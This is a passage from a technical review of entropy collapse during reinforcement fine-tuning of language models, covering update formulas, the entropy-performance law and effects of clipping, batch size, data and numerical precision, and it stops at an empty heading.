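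The extreme scores probably don't come from the high-probability, high-advantage tokens that Cui and colleagues describe as typically lowering entropy. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, and with eight responses per prompt a pass-or-fail reward cannot give an advantage above about 2.65. A high-probability token in a rewarded response could therefore score 5.654 only if the average log-probability in the batch were below about −2, but the models in the previous section had entropies of around half a nat or less. An improbable token in a response with a negative advantage can easily reach that score. The sharpest local losses of entropy thus seem to come from suppressing unusual tokens in failed responses, which also fits the concentration that Yu, Li and Wu found there.

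### What the 2026 theory adds

*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact threshold for what counts as a likely token. If an update raises one token's logit and leaves the others unchanged, entropy falls when the token's probability is above exp(−H) and rises when it is below. Penalizing the token has the opposite effect on entropy. The quantity exp(H) is the effective number of choices, so the threshold is the probability each token would have if that many were equally likely. In the three-token example, exp(H) is 2.45 and the threshold is 0.41.

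A GRPO step on a sampled token k also lowers the other logits, in proportion to their probabilities. Wang and colleagues define a score S_k = p_k(H + log p_k), where p_k is the token's probability, and derive

ΔH ≈ −α(S_k − Σ p_i S_i),

where α is the learning rate times the advantage when the samples come from the current policy. Rewarding a token lowers entropy only if its score is above the policy's average score. In the example, the scores are 0.232, −0.092 and −0.140, and the average is 0.098.

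Wang and colleagues also prove that the term in brackets averages zero over tokens sampled from the current policy. So if rewards were unrelated to the tokens the model sampled, the expected entropy change would be zero to first order at any learning rate. A steady fall in entropy at this order requires a correlation between advantage and probability, as in the covariance formula.

These results concern the logits directly, but training adjusts the model's weights, and the same weights affect the logits of every token in every context. Rewarding "thus" may also raise the probability of "therefore". Petrenko and colleagues derive a formula that allows for this overlap:

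ΔH ≈ −α E[A(a) L(a′) u(a)·u(a′)].

Here α is the learning rate, and a and a′ are two tokens drawn independently from the policy. L is a token's log-probability minus its average, and u is the gradient of that log-probability with respect to the weights. The dot product u(a)·u(a′) measures how much an update that raises the probability of a also raises that of a′. If the gradients of different tokens are at right angles, the formula reduces, up to scale, to the ordinary-gradient covariance of Cui and colleagues. If they overlap, rewarding a rare token can also strengthen a common one, and entropy may fall where the simpler formula predicts a rise. The formula still covers only an update computed from one context, while a real batch combines updates to the same weights from thousands of contexts.

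Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, also drop the tabular assumption, which they say fails even for a simple neural network. They require only that each update be small. If a positive advantage raises the probability of token k, other tokens must lose the same total amount. Let w_i be the share of k's gain that comes from token i. Entropy then falls when

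log p_k > Σ w_i log p_i,

where the sum runs over all tokens except k. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the other tokens' log-probabilities. When only one logit moves, this condition is equivalent to the threshold exp(−H). The greater generality has a cost, because the shares depend on the update itself. The condition can explain a change in entropy but can't predict it from the policy and the rewards alone.

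Li and colleagues proved a similar condition for whole responses and checked it while training Qwen3-4B-Base. The responses' average log-probability was above the threshold whether training used only positive advantages, only negative ones, or GRPO's mixture. Above that threshold, reinforcing successes should lower entropy, and penalizing failures should raise it. These effects don't cancel under GRPO, even though its advantages average zero within each group, because the model was consistently more confident in its successful responses than in its failed ones, and confidence enlarges the effect. Training only on failures can raise the expected reward while entropy increases, so whether entropy rises or falls depends on which responses the model learns from.

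Li and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could accelerate the decline in entropy. As a model becomes more confident in certain correct solutions, it samples them more often and reinforces them again, while failures that might offset the decline become scarce. GRPO's scaling of advantages partly counteracts this. If seven of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 0.38 and the single failure has one of −2.65. But a group with no failures produces no gradient, so it can't offset the decline.

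It is also unclear how much of the collapse comes from reusing each batch for several updates. Petrenko and colleagues argue that reuse amplifies the loss of entropy, although a model whose preferences already match the reward will lose entropy without reuse. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, compared eight updates per batch with one on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Entropy followed almost the same path in both runs, starting at about 0.25 nats, dropping sharply within 50 steps and soon coming close to zero.

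Xu and colleagues then estimated the entropy change from each token, using a related formula that keeps the tabular assumption. The sum of these estimates was strongly negative during those 50 steps and approached zero as entropy levelled off. Collapse therefore doesn't require batch reuse. However, the comparison may understate the effect of reuse. In their main experiments, they used a learning rate 2.83 times as high for training with one update per batch. If they did the same here, the larger steps would have made up for some of the missing updates.

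### Lost signal in groups of responses

Low entropy slows training because a concentrated policy tends to produce near-identical responses to a prompt that earn the same reward. In GRPO, a group of responses with equal rewards provides no learning signal.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight independent responses contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

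When the success rate is 50%, 99% of groups provide a signal. That share falls to 57% at a 90% success rate and to about 8% at 99%, where about 40 of 512 prompts would affect the update. Larger groups help, but at a 99% success rate, fewer than half the groups would contain a failure even with 64 responses per prompt.

The formula gives the same result for success rates of 1% and 99%. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a problem 99% of the time therefore receives as few useful groups as one that solves it 99% of the time, although it has far more left to gain. Training can reinforce only the responses that the model samples, and if a correct response has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a group of eight has only a 0.8% chance of including it.

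The relevant entropy here is uncertainty about the reward, which can be low even when varied wording keeps token entropy high. Low token entropy makes it more likely that all responses in a group get the same reward, but the share of groups with mixed rewards measures the remaining training signal directly, and logging it takes almost no extra computation.

### Smaller gradients at low entropy

Even the exact gradient, computed without sampling, shrinks as entropy falls. For a tabular policy, each entry of the gradient is a token's probability times its advantage, π(a)A(a). When one token has nearly all the probability, its reward is nearly the average reward, so its advantage is close to zero. The other tokens may have large advantages, but their probabilities are tiny.

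In the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a reward for the likeliest token, the gradient has a length of 0.31. If training brings the probabilities to 0.99, 0.0075 and 0.0025, the length falls to 0.013. An ordinary gradient step with η = 0.1 then lowers entropy by only 0.00008 nats, a hundredth of the drop from the same step at the original probabilities. A run with entropy near zero can therefore continue for many steps with little change in the logged entropy. If the reward is instead for the token with probability 0.0025, the gradient is even shorter, at 0.0035, although the model fails almost every time.

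Shen (2025) turns this observation into a general bound in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*. The length of the gradient of the expected reward is at most 2H, where H is the entropy summed over the whole response, so when entropy reaches zero, the gradient is also zero and learning stops. The proof uses −log p ≥ 1 − p, which implies that the entropy at each position is at least Σ π(a)(1 − π(a)). That sum also limits how much the probabilities can respond to a change in the logits.

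Shen's bound on the length of the gradient assumes separate logits for every context and rewards between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, it restricts training only when very little entropy remains. With one pass-or-fail reward per response, the squared length of the gradient cannot exceed the variance of the reward, which is at most 0.25, so the length cannot exceed 0.5 at any entropy. Shen's bound is below 0.5 only when the whole response has less than 0.25 nats of entropy. For a response of 1,000 tokens, that is an average below 0.00025 nats per token, far below the values in most of the logs discussed so far.

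In a real network, a small gradient in the logits also may not produce a small update. The gradient in the weights depends on how strongly the weights affect the logits. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which Shen used, divide each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so a uniformly smaller gradient can still produce steps of similar length. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which enlarges the advantages when only one response has a different reward.

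Shen also shows that if the gradient has a length of at most ε, the policy's expected reward on a prompt falls short of the best possible by at most ε/C, where C is proportional to the probability that the policy gives to its most likely optimal response. A policy that often samples an optimal response must therefore be close to the best reward when its gradient is close to zero. But if the policy gives almost no probability to any optimal response, C is close to zero and the shortfall can be large. Near-zero entropy therefore indicates that learning has slowed, but it can occur whether the model has learned to do its task well or has converged on poor responses.

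Shen's experiments are broadly consistent with the theory. Shen trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model on 7,500 problems, with 16 responses per prompt. Under GRPO, entropy was largely gone after about 175 steps, and the test score levelled off at around the same time. A second run added a standard entropy bonus to the objective. Its entropy began to fluctuate sharply instead of running out, but its score still levelled off at around the same step. That plateau must have had a cause other than exhausted entropy, though exhausted entropy may still explain the first one.

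## How well entropy predicts performance and plateaus

The strongest evidence for using entropy as a gauge comes from Cui and colleagues, who could calculate a model's accuracy on test problems from its token entropy across many training runs, using a formula with two fitted constants. The formula worked for models of very different sizes, in both mathematics and coding. If it held everywhere, developers could tell from a run's entropy how much of the available improvement it had already made.

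### The entropy-performance law

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, three Mistral models, two Llama models and DeepSeek-Math-7B. To keep training stable, they matched the difficulty of the problems to the models. The Qwen models and the largest Mistral model trained on a harder set of mathematics problems and also on coding, while the others trained only on grade-school math word problems. The researchers measured entropy on batches of training prompts, and accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and two sets of held-out coding problems.

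In every run, entropy dropped sharply at first and then declined towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average across 11 runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were about 94% and 93%.

The fitted relation is

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is validation accuracy, H is token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Its slope is −a exp(H), so a determines how much accuracy a model gains for each nat of entropy it loses. At zero entropy, exp(H) equals 1 and accuracy reaches b − a, the predicted ceiling.

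Suppose a model starts at 0.5 nats with an accuracy of 20%, and its ceiling is 50%. Then a is 46.2 percentage points and b is 96.2. When entropy has fallen to 0.25 nats, accuracy is 36.9%. Accuracy therefore rises 16.9 points over the first quarter of a nat and the remaining 13.1 points over the second.

Cui and colleagues conclude that the constants a and b depend on the model and its training data but not on the algorithm. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, RLOO and PRIME, which compute advantages differently, all three runs followed the same curve. Changing the training data changed the constants. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both constants varied smoothly with the logarithm of model size, so the researchers propose using small models to forecast the final accuracy of larger ones. They do not report testing this on a model left out of the fit.

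They also caution that the law may not be universal, because other researchers had seen different entropy patterns when starting from different models or training on responses the policy had not generated.

### What the forecast requires

To test the law as a forecast, Cui and colleagues fitted its coefficients a and b to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200. The average root-mean-square error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. For the final step alone, it was 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding.

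These errors are small, but the formula contains no time variable. To predict accuracy at step 150, a developer needs the entropy at step 150, and has to either train that far or forecast the entropy separately. The formula gives only the accuracy ceiling in advance, and a run reaches that ceiling only if its entropy falls to zero. The formula doesn't give the step at which this would happen.

Most of the improvement probably came before the forecast began. The 36 steps were about 15% of the run, which corresponds to 360 gradient steps in a run of 2,400. The average run had made 76% of its gain by gradient step 200. If the Qwen2.5 runs improved at a similar pace, the forecast covered less than a quarter of the total gain, or at most 7 of the 30 points in the example above. A forecast with an error of about one point would still be much better than assuming no further improvement, but Cui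 and colleagues report no comparison with a simpler forecast, such as a curve fitted to accuracy over time.

The exponential shape is also hard to confirm over such a small range of entropy. In the example, a straight line from the starting point to the ceiling gives an accuracy of 35% at 0.25 nats, while the law gives 36.9%. The two never differ by more than about two points, which is not much larger than the reported forecasting errors. The data are stronger evidence for a smooth, decreasing relation than for this particular formula.

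### Two quantities that level off together

A good fit also does not show that losing entropy produces the gain in accuracy. Suppose entropy decays as H = H₀ exp(−t/τ_H), where t is the number of steps and τ_H sets the speed. Suppose that accuracy approaches its final level R_final separately, with a shortfall of c exp(−t/τ_R). Eliminating t gives

R = R_final − c (H/H₀)^(τ_H/τ_R).

Accuracy can be an exact, smooth function of entropy even when neither affects the other. If both change at the same speed, the function is a straight line. Any other logged metric that fell on a similar schedule would fit accuracy about as well.

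Having many data points does little to rule this out. Cui and colleagues fitted their two constants to more than 200 measurements, but successive checkpoints come from the same run, so they are not independent tests. A common cause could also flatten both the entropy and accuracy curves. If the learning rate declines during training, for example, the policy changes more slowly, and so do its entropy and accuracy. The same happens as the model runs out of problems on which its responses earn different rewards.

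The covariance theory gives a reason to expect a real connection between entropy and performance, since reinforcing correct responses that were already likely raises accuracy and lowers entropy. But in that case the same update causes both changes, rather than one causing the other.

The evidence for the theory is also mixed. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, recorded the covariance between log-probabilities and advantages under five training settings and found that it had only a weak rank correlation with the step-to-step change in entropy. They suspect the AdamW optimizer is the cause, because the theory assumes plain gradient descent.

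### Equal entropy with different batch sizes

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports two runs with the same model, data and entropy that performed differently, so entropy alone did not determine performance. Both runs started from a model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on examples of written-out reasoning, and trained it by reinforcement learning on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held out for validation. They used the paper's ScaleRL recipe, which combines several existing techniques and has no KL penalty. One run used 768 responses for each gradient step and the other used 2,048.

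The researchers measured entropy on the held-out problems, so changes in the mix of training prompts could not affect it. After the same number of steps, the two runs had nearly identical entropy, but the run with the larger batch did much better on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition. On outside benchmarks, runs with smaller batches also stopped improving early, even while their accuracy on the held-out problems kept rising. A developer watching entropy alone could not have told which run would plateau first on the outside benchmarks.

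To estimate where accuracy would end up, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy on the held-out problems:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting accuracy, A is the ceiling, and C is the computation used so far, in GPU-hours. C_mid is the computation at which the run has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The fitted ceiling was 0.610 for the smaller batch and 0.645 for the larger. Three runs with the smaller batch gave ceilings within 0.015 of their average, so the researchers use an error margin of 0.02. The gap of 0.035 is larger than that margin, but the two estimates' ranges overlap slightly, so the difference in ceilings is less certain than the advantage on AIME 2024.

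The comparison depends on matching the runs by step. A step with the larger batch uses 2.7 times as many responses and takes longer. According to the fitted curves, after 8,000 GPU-hours the smaller batch has made 90% of its eventual gain and the larger batch only 37%. With equal computation, the smaller batch is ahead early on and the larger one overtakes it later. Khatri and colleagues describe the larger batch as ahead "at every stage", which agrees with these curves only if a stage means a number of steps.

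Entropy therefore did not reflect a large difference in effort. One likely explanation is that averaging over more responses gives a less noisy estimate of which changes raise the reward. AdamW keeps updates at a similar size, so both policies may move about as far per step, with the larger-batch policy moving in a better direction.

This result doesn't directly refute the entropy-performance law. Khatri and colleagues didn't fit the law's formula to their runs, which started from a fine-tuned model and used a different loss function. Each run might still follow a curve of the same form, but the two curves would need different constants, so the same entropy would correspond to different accuracies. Cui and colleagues' evidence that the algorithm doesn't matter came from changing how it computes advantages, so it doesn't extend to batch size.

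Other technical choices changed the ceiling even with the same model and data. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. But when Khatri and colleagues removed single components from their finished recipe, most of the ceilings stayed within the margin of error. Many choices may therefore have little effect on the ceiling, but a developer can't assume that b − a is fixed by the model and its data.

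### Rising accuracy at steady entropy

Jin and colleagues tested the supposed trade more directly by training a model while keeping its entropy near the starting level. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on about 17,000 problems. Each batch had 256 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt sampled at temperature 1 and limited to 4,096 tokens each. Before training, the model's entropy on responses to 1,000 of the training prompts was 0.366 nats. The researchers set this as the target for a controller that adjusted an entropy bonus during training.

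With the controller, entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising. Without it, entropy collapsed, and accuracy rose quickly but soon levelled off at a lower value. From a starting accuracy of 10.0%, the controlled run reached 34.0% and ended with an entropy of 0.31 nats, while the uncontrolled run reached 31.4% and ended at 0.018 nats.

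The law's curve, R = −a exp(H) + b, gives an accuracy of about 14% at 0.31 nats when drawn through the start and end of the uncontrolled run. The controlled run was 20 points above that. Its accuracy also kept improving after entropy had recovered, although the curve predicts a fall. At least for this model, then, large gains in accuracy don't require a lasting loss of token entropy.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence that keeping entropy high improves the final result. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, more than the 2.6-point gap between the runs. Over five mathematics benchmarks, the controlled run averaged 45.4% and the uncontrolled run 45.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the uncontrolled run scored 12.4% and the controlled run 6.3%.

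The result also covers only token entropy. Answer entropy can fall while token entropy stays level or rises, as happened in two of the models Wu and colleagues measured. The final answers in the controlled run may well have become less varied while the wording stayed as varied as before.

Cui and colleagues stated their law for runs without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, so it does not cover runs that control entropy. Their own results match those of Jin and colleagues on this point. Their method, KL-Cov, kept entropy at more than ten times the level at which ordinary GRPO plateaued, and raised average accuracy by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. They report no observed relationship between entropy and performance after intervening on entropy.

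This restriction affects how a developer can use an entropy budget. Stopping a run when entropy reaches a limit doesn't change the training process, so the law could still apply up to that point. But if the developer holds entropy above a limit, the process changes, and they can no longer infer accuracy from the old curve.

### Comparing finished models

Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and performance. A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. They sampled 64 responses to each question and used two scores, pass@64 and Avg@64, which is the average share of correct responses. The models trained on mathematics, so LiveCodeBench and IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, are outside their training domain. The researchers repeated the analysis with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

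| Benchmark | Qwen, Avg@64 | Qwen, pass@64 | Llama, Avg@64 | Llama, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 | −0.09 | 0.39 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.46 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 | −0.03 | −0.31 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 | 0.03 | −0.26 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 | −0.49 | −0.12 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.89 | −0.19 | −0.54 | −0.89 |
| IF-Eval | 0.63 | −0.32 | −0.83 | 0.46 |

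Jin and colleagues describe these as correlations with entropy during training, but the Qwen coefficients appear to come from comparing finished models. Recalculating the Avg@64 correlations from the published results of 29 trained models gives exactly the reported values for AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and IF-Eval. The table is therefore a test of whether a developer can use final entropy to compare models that started from the same point but were trained with different settings, data or methods of entropy control. It doesn't show whether accuracy rises as entropy falls within a run.

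Entropy does not predict average accuracy in mathematics. The final entropy of the 29 Qwen models ranged from 0.015 to 0.88 nats, a sixtyfold difference, but their average accuracy over the five benchmarks ranged only from 41.2% to 45.7%. A model with an entropy of 0.017 nats had one of the best averages, 45.5%. Yu, Li and Wu also found that accuracy rankings did not follow entropy across the methods they compared.

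The strong negative correlation on LiveCodeBench may partly reflect sampling at a temperature of 1. At that temperature, a high-entropy model more often draws an unlikely token, and a single wrong token can break a program. The correlation shrinks to −0.19 for pass@64, which fits this explanation, because a model then needs only one correct program in 64 attempts. This explanation can't account for IF-Eval, where models with higher entropy had better average scores.

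For Qwen, high-entropy models had moderately higher pass@64 on MATH500, AMC 2023 and Minerva, as one would expect if entropy preserved a wider range of solutions. For Llama, none of the three correlations was positive. The Llama results are weak evidence in either direction, because their values imply a comparison of only six models. With so few, even the correlation of −0.83 on IF-Eval narrowly misses the usual 5% significance threshold.

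If the 29 Qwen models were fully independent, a coefficient would need to be beyond about ±0.37 to pass the same threshold, but many of them share most of their settings. Their entropy figures also come from the last training step, while their scores come from whichever checkpoint did best on AIME 2025. If a model peaked early and then kept losing entropy, the two figures describe different versions of it.

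Entropy was a better guide to the variety of a model's wording. Jin and colleagues measured variety by the share of distinct word sequences in responses to AIME 2024 problems, at successive checkpoints of four Qwen runs with different entropy bonuses or penalties. This share had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with entropy. They also found that training narrowed the gap between the probabilities the model gave to its correct and incorrect responses. The gap was smallest in the runs with the most severe entropy collapse, so the model's confidence in a response was a weaker sign of correctness in those runs.

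### Forecasting within one recipe

The law is still useful for forecasting when the starting model, data, batch size, algorithm and numerical precision stay the same. A developer can fit a and b to early checkpoints, then use the logged entropy to estimate accuracy between benchmark tests. This saves computation because training systems already record entropy, whereas each benchmark test requires many new responses. If any of these conditions changes, the developer would need to fit a and b again.

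Performance can also be forecast from the amount of computation, which developers plan in advance. Khatri and colleagues fitted their S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run with the 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely matched the accuracy the model reached by 100,000 hours. Neither Cui and colleagues nor Khatri and colleagues report whether using entropy would reduce the error of such a forecast.

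The same run also shows how much a predicted ceiling can depend on the formula. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 100%, although accuracy was levelling off near 65%. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 74%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% in both cases. The ceiling b − a is the same kind of extrapolation, and it is most reliable when entropy is already close to zero and the model has little left to gain.

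Performance can also plateau without low entropy. In the uncontrolled runs of Cui and colleagues and Jin and colleagues, performance plateaued as entropy collapsed. But Shen's run with an entropy bonus levelled off even though its entropy had not collapsed, so a developer who waited for entropy to approach zero would have missed the plateau.

Late in training, entropy changes too little to help a developer decide whether to continue. In the earlier example, once entropy has fallen 94% from its initial 0.5 nats, only 0.03 nats remain, and under the law, losing them would raise accuracy by 1.4 points. If that run followed the average timing, this last decline would be spread over 1,600 gradient steps. Differences between batches of prompts could easily hide it, so testing accuracy on a fixed set of held-out problems would be more informative.

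## What changes entropy besides the strength of optimization

A forecast from entropy works only while the training recipe stays the same, because several parts of the recipe also change entropy. Some make it fall faster and others make it rise, often with little effect on accuracy. This matters for two of the tests of a pressure measure, specificity (the measure should respond to pressure and little else) and comparability (the same value should indicate the same pressure in different runs). Much of the evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who varied clipping, updates per batch and training data in experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

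### Clipping limits

GRPO's upper clipping limit is (1 + ε_high) times a token's old probability, so it restricts rare tokens far more than common ones. With ε_high at 0.2, a token with an old probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which a probability can never reach.

DAPO raises the upper limit, ε_high, from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower limit, ε_low, at 0.2. A token that starts at a probability of 0.001 and grows by the full allowance in every batch reaches 0.5 in about 34 batches under the standard limit and about 25 under the higher one. As rare rewarded tokens become more likely, the probability of common ones falls and entropy rises.

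Jin and colleagues compared five clipping settings. The model's entropy before training was about 0.37 nats. The accuracy figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 responses per question.

| Clipping | ε_low | ε_high | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy (%) | pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Higher upper limit | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
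| Looser lower limit | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Tighter lower limit | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| None | – | – | 0.067 | 44.9 | 72.0 |

Raising the upper limit made entropy rise instead of fall. That run ended with thirty times the entropy of the standard run, but its average accuracy was only one point lower. A developer who measured optimization pressure by the fall in entropy would conclude that the standard run had applied very strong pressure and the other run none.

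The lower limit, (1 − ε_low) times the old probability, applies to tokens in failed responses and works in the opposite direction. Jin and colleagues argue that a tighter limit (a smaller ε_low) preserves entropy by stopping rare tokens from becoming even rarer. Their results fit this explanation, although the differences are only a few hundredths of a nat.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same conclusion mathematically. For a natural-gradient step, they split the entropy change at one position into three parts. Up to a constant factor,

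ΔH ≈ η { E[A s] + p E[max(−A, 0) s | low] − q E[max(A, 0) s | high] },

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage and s = −log π(a) − H measures how much more surprising token a is than the average token. The probability that a sampled token has passed the lower limit is p, and the probability that it has passed the upper limit is q. "Low" and "high" mark averages over those tokens.

The first part comes from the reward and would exist even without clipping. If the tokens that pass the limits are mostly rare, s is positive for them, so the lower limit adds entropy and the upper limit removes it. Park and colleagues stress that these signs don't hold for every distribution. The signs depend on the fact that pretrained language models put most of their probability on a few tokens. The derivation also assumes separate logits for every context, but Park and colleagues report seeing the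 same effects when they trained models on mathematics.

The run without clipping in the table suggests that the lower limit also affects entropy. If only the upper limit mattered, removing it should have raised entropy at least as much as loosening it did, but entropy in that run fell to less than a fifth of its starting value. The run that set ε_high to 0.28 still had its lower limit, which probably helped keep rare tokens available. The run without clipping also shows that the reward alone can cause most of a collapse.

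Clipping does little to limit the total change in entropy. Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every token's probability stays within the clipping limits, entropy after a batch is between 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high times its earlier value. With ε_low at 0.2, ten batches at the lower bound would still remove 89% of the entropy. In actual training, entropy can also move outside these bounds, because clipping only removes a token's contribution to the gradient, and updates from other tokens can still push its probability past the limit.

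### Updates per batch

Jin and colleagues also varied the number of updates per batch of responses. They split each batch into one, two or four parts and updated the model once on each part, keeping the other settings fixed. Each response was used in only one update, but after the first update, the remaining responses came from an older version of the policy.

With standard clipping, final entropy was 0.118 nats for one update per batch, 0.023 for two and 0.018 for four. With the higher upper clipping limit, entropy rose, and it rose faster with more updates. The clipping therefore determined whether entropy rose or fell, and extra updates strengthened that trend.

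More updates also raised the reward on the training problems, so under standard clipping the faster fall in entropy accompanied stronger optimization. But the faster fall was a poor indicator of performance on new problems. Average accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.1% with one update to 45.0% with four, while pass@64 dropped from 74.4% to 71.3%. Jin and colleagues suspect overfitting.

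The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are less favourable. Increasing the number of updates from one to four lowered final entropy from 0.136 to 0.038 nats and raised the training reward, but average accuracy in mathematics fell from 26.0% to 21.4%. More than half of that drop came from one benchmark, AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems.

Jin and colleagues' Qwen results seem to conflict with the nearly identical entropy curves that Xu and colleagues found for one and eight updates per batch. This may be because Jin and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, so more updates meant more total movement, which may not have been true in Xu and colleagues' comparison.

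### Successful and failed responses

The largest differences in entropy came from changing which responses the model learned from. Jin and colleagues trained one Qwen model only on the better responses in each group (tokens with advantages of zero or above) and another only on the worse ones (tokens with advantages of zero or below).

The model that learned from better responses lost almost all its entropy, ending at 0.015 nats, while the one that learned from worse responses ended at 0.884 nats, more than twice the starting value. Average accuracy in mathematics roughly doubled in both cases, from 20.4% before training to 42.3% and 42.7%, respectively.

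This fits the analysis by Li and colleagues, in which reinforcing confident successes lowers entropy and penalizing confident failures raises it.

### Training data

To test the effect of data, Jin and colleagues sorted about 17,000 training problems into 1,000 clusters by the starting model's internal representations of them. They built five training sets, with 616 to 10,001 problems, from the largest clusters. They then drew random sets of the same five sizes, and these sets should be more varied.

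The clustered set gave lower final entropy than the random one at four of the five sizes. These gaps were at most 0.017 nats, and Jin and colleagues report only one result for each set, so the evidence that variety matters is weak. Set size had a clearer effect. Entropy ended at 0.118 nats with the full data, at 0.086 and 0.090 with the two sets of 1,246 problems, and at 0.024 and 0.029 with the two sets of 616.

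Jin and colleagues attribute the lower entropy to less diverse data, but repetition is another possible cause. Each batch had 256 prompts, so training would go through a set of 616 prompts in fewer than three batches and the full set in about 66. If all the runs had the same number of steps, the model saw each problem in the smallest sets about 28 times as often as each problem in the full set. It would then master those problems sooner and keep reinforcing answers that it already preferred.

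Lower entropy did not consistently mean better or worse accuracy. The model trained on 616 clustered problems had about a fifth of the entropy of the model trained on the full data, but its average accuracy was slightly higher, at 45.1% compared with 44.1%. The model trained on 616 random problems had nearly the same entropy as the one trained on clustered problems but averaged only 41.2%. Both had a lower pass@64 (69.6% and 71.8%) than the model trained on the full data (74.4%).

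The kind of task can affect entropy even more than the number of examples does. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with three algorithms on two tasks. In AppWorld, the model writes code that operates simulated apps to complete everyday tasks, while AIME consists of competition mathematics. RLOO made one update from each batch, while GRPO and DAPO went through each batch twice.

| Algorithm | AppWorld: entropy change | AppWorld: tasks completed | AIME: entropy change | AIME 2024: accuracy |
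|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | −36% | 77% | +28% | 53% |
| GRPO | −57% | 67% | +40% | 51% |
| DAPO | +298% | 73% | +519% | 43% |

The figures are averages over three runs at each run's best checkpoint, and the AppWorld scores are for its standard test set. Starting from the same model, GRPO lowered entropy on one task and raised it on the other. Timing may explain part of the difference, since performance on AIME peaked very early, before entropy had much time to fall. Response length may also contribute, because Petrenko and colleagues limited AIME responses to 4,096 tokens, which forced the model to reason more briefly. Even if either explanation is correct, a developer still couldn't use the two entropy changes to compare optimization pressure.

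### Numerical precision

Rounding in the training software can also reverse the trend in entropy. To calculate the probability ratio for clipping, the software subtracts two log-probabilities and exponentiates the difference. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software first rounds these log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

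For a token with a probability of about 0.01, the log-probability is −4.6, and neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.031 apart. Rounding both log-probabilities can therefore change the ratio by about 3%, enough to put some tokens on the wrong side of a clipping limit. In measurements during DAPO training, rounding made more tokens pass the upper limit and fewer pass the lower one. Both changes lower entropy, counteracting the effect of DAPO's higher upper limit.

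Petrenko and colleagues made two corrections, keeping the model's outputs in full precision and training in float16. Float16 is another 16-bit format, with three more bits of precision than bfloat16 but a smaller range of values. Training in float16 also reduced the mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them.

When Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AppWorld with DAPO, entropy averaged over three runs collapsed without the two precision corrections and rose rapidly with both. The corrections also improved training across the models and algorithms tested, so precision affected performance as well as entropy. Khatri and colleagues likewise found that higher precision in the final layer raised the accuracy ceiling. Petrenko and colleagues conclude that rounding may have caused some of the collapses in earlier work.

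Their explanation of the mechanism is less certain than the effect. They prove that rounding makes the calculated ratio too high on average, but by their formula the average error for a token with a probability of 0.01 is only about 0.008%, while the clipping limit is 20% away. They also report that rounding changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens. A few tokens may have a large influence, as other work on entropy has found, or float16 may have helped mainly by reducing the mismatch between the two programs. Rounding the outputs made no measurable difference to RLOO, in which clipping has no effect because there is only one update per batch.

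### Random rewards

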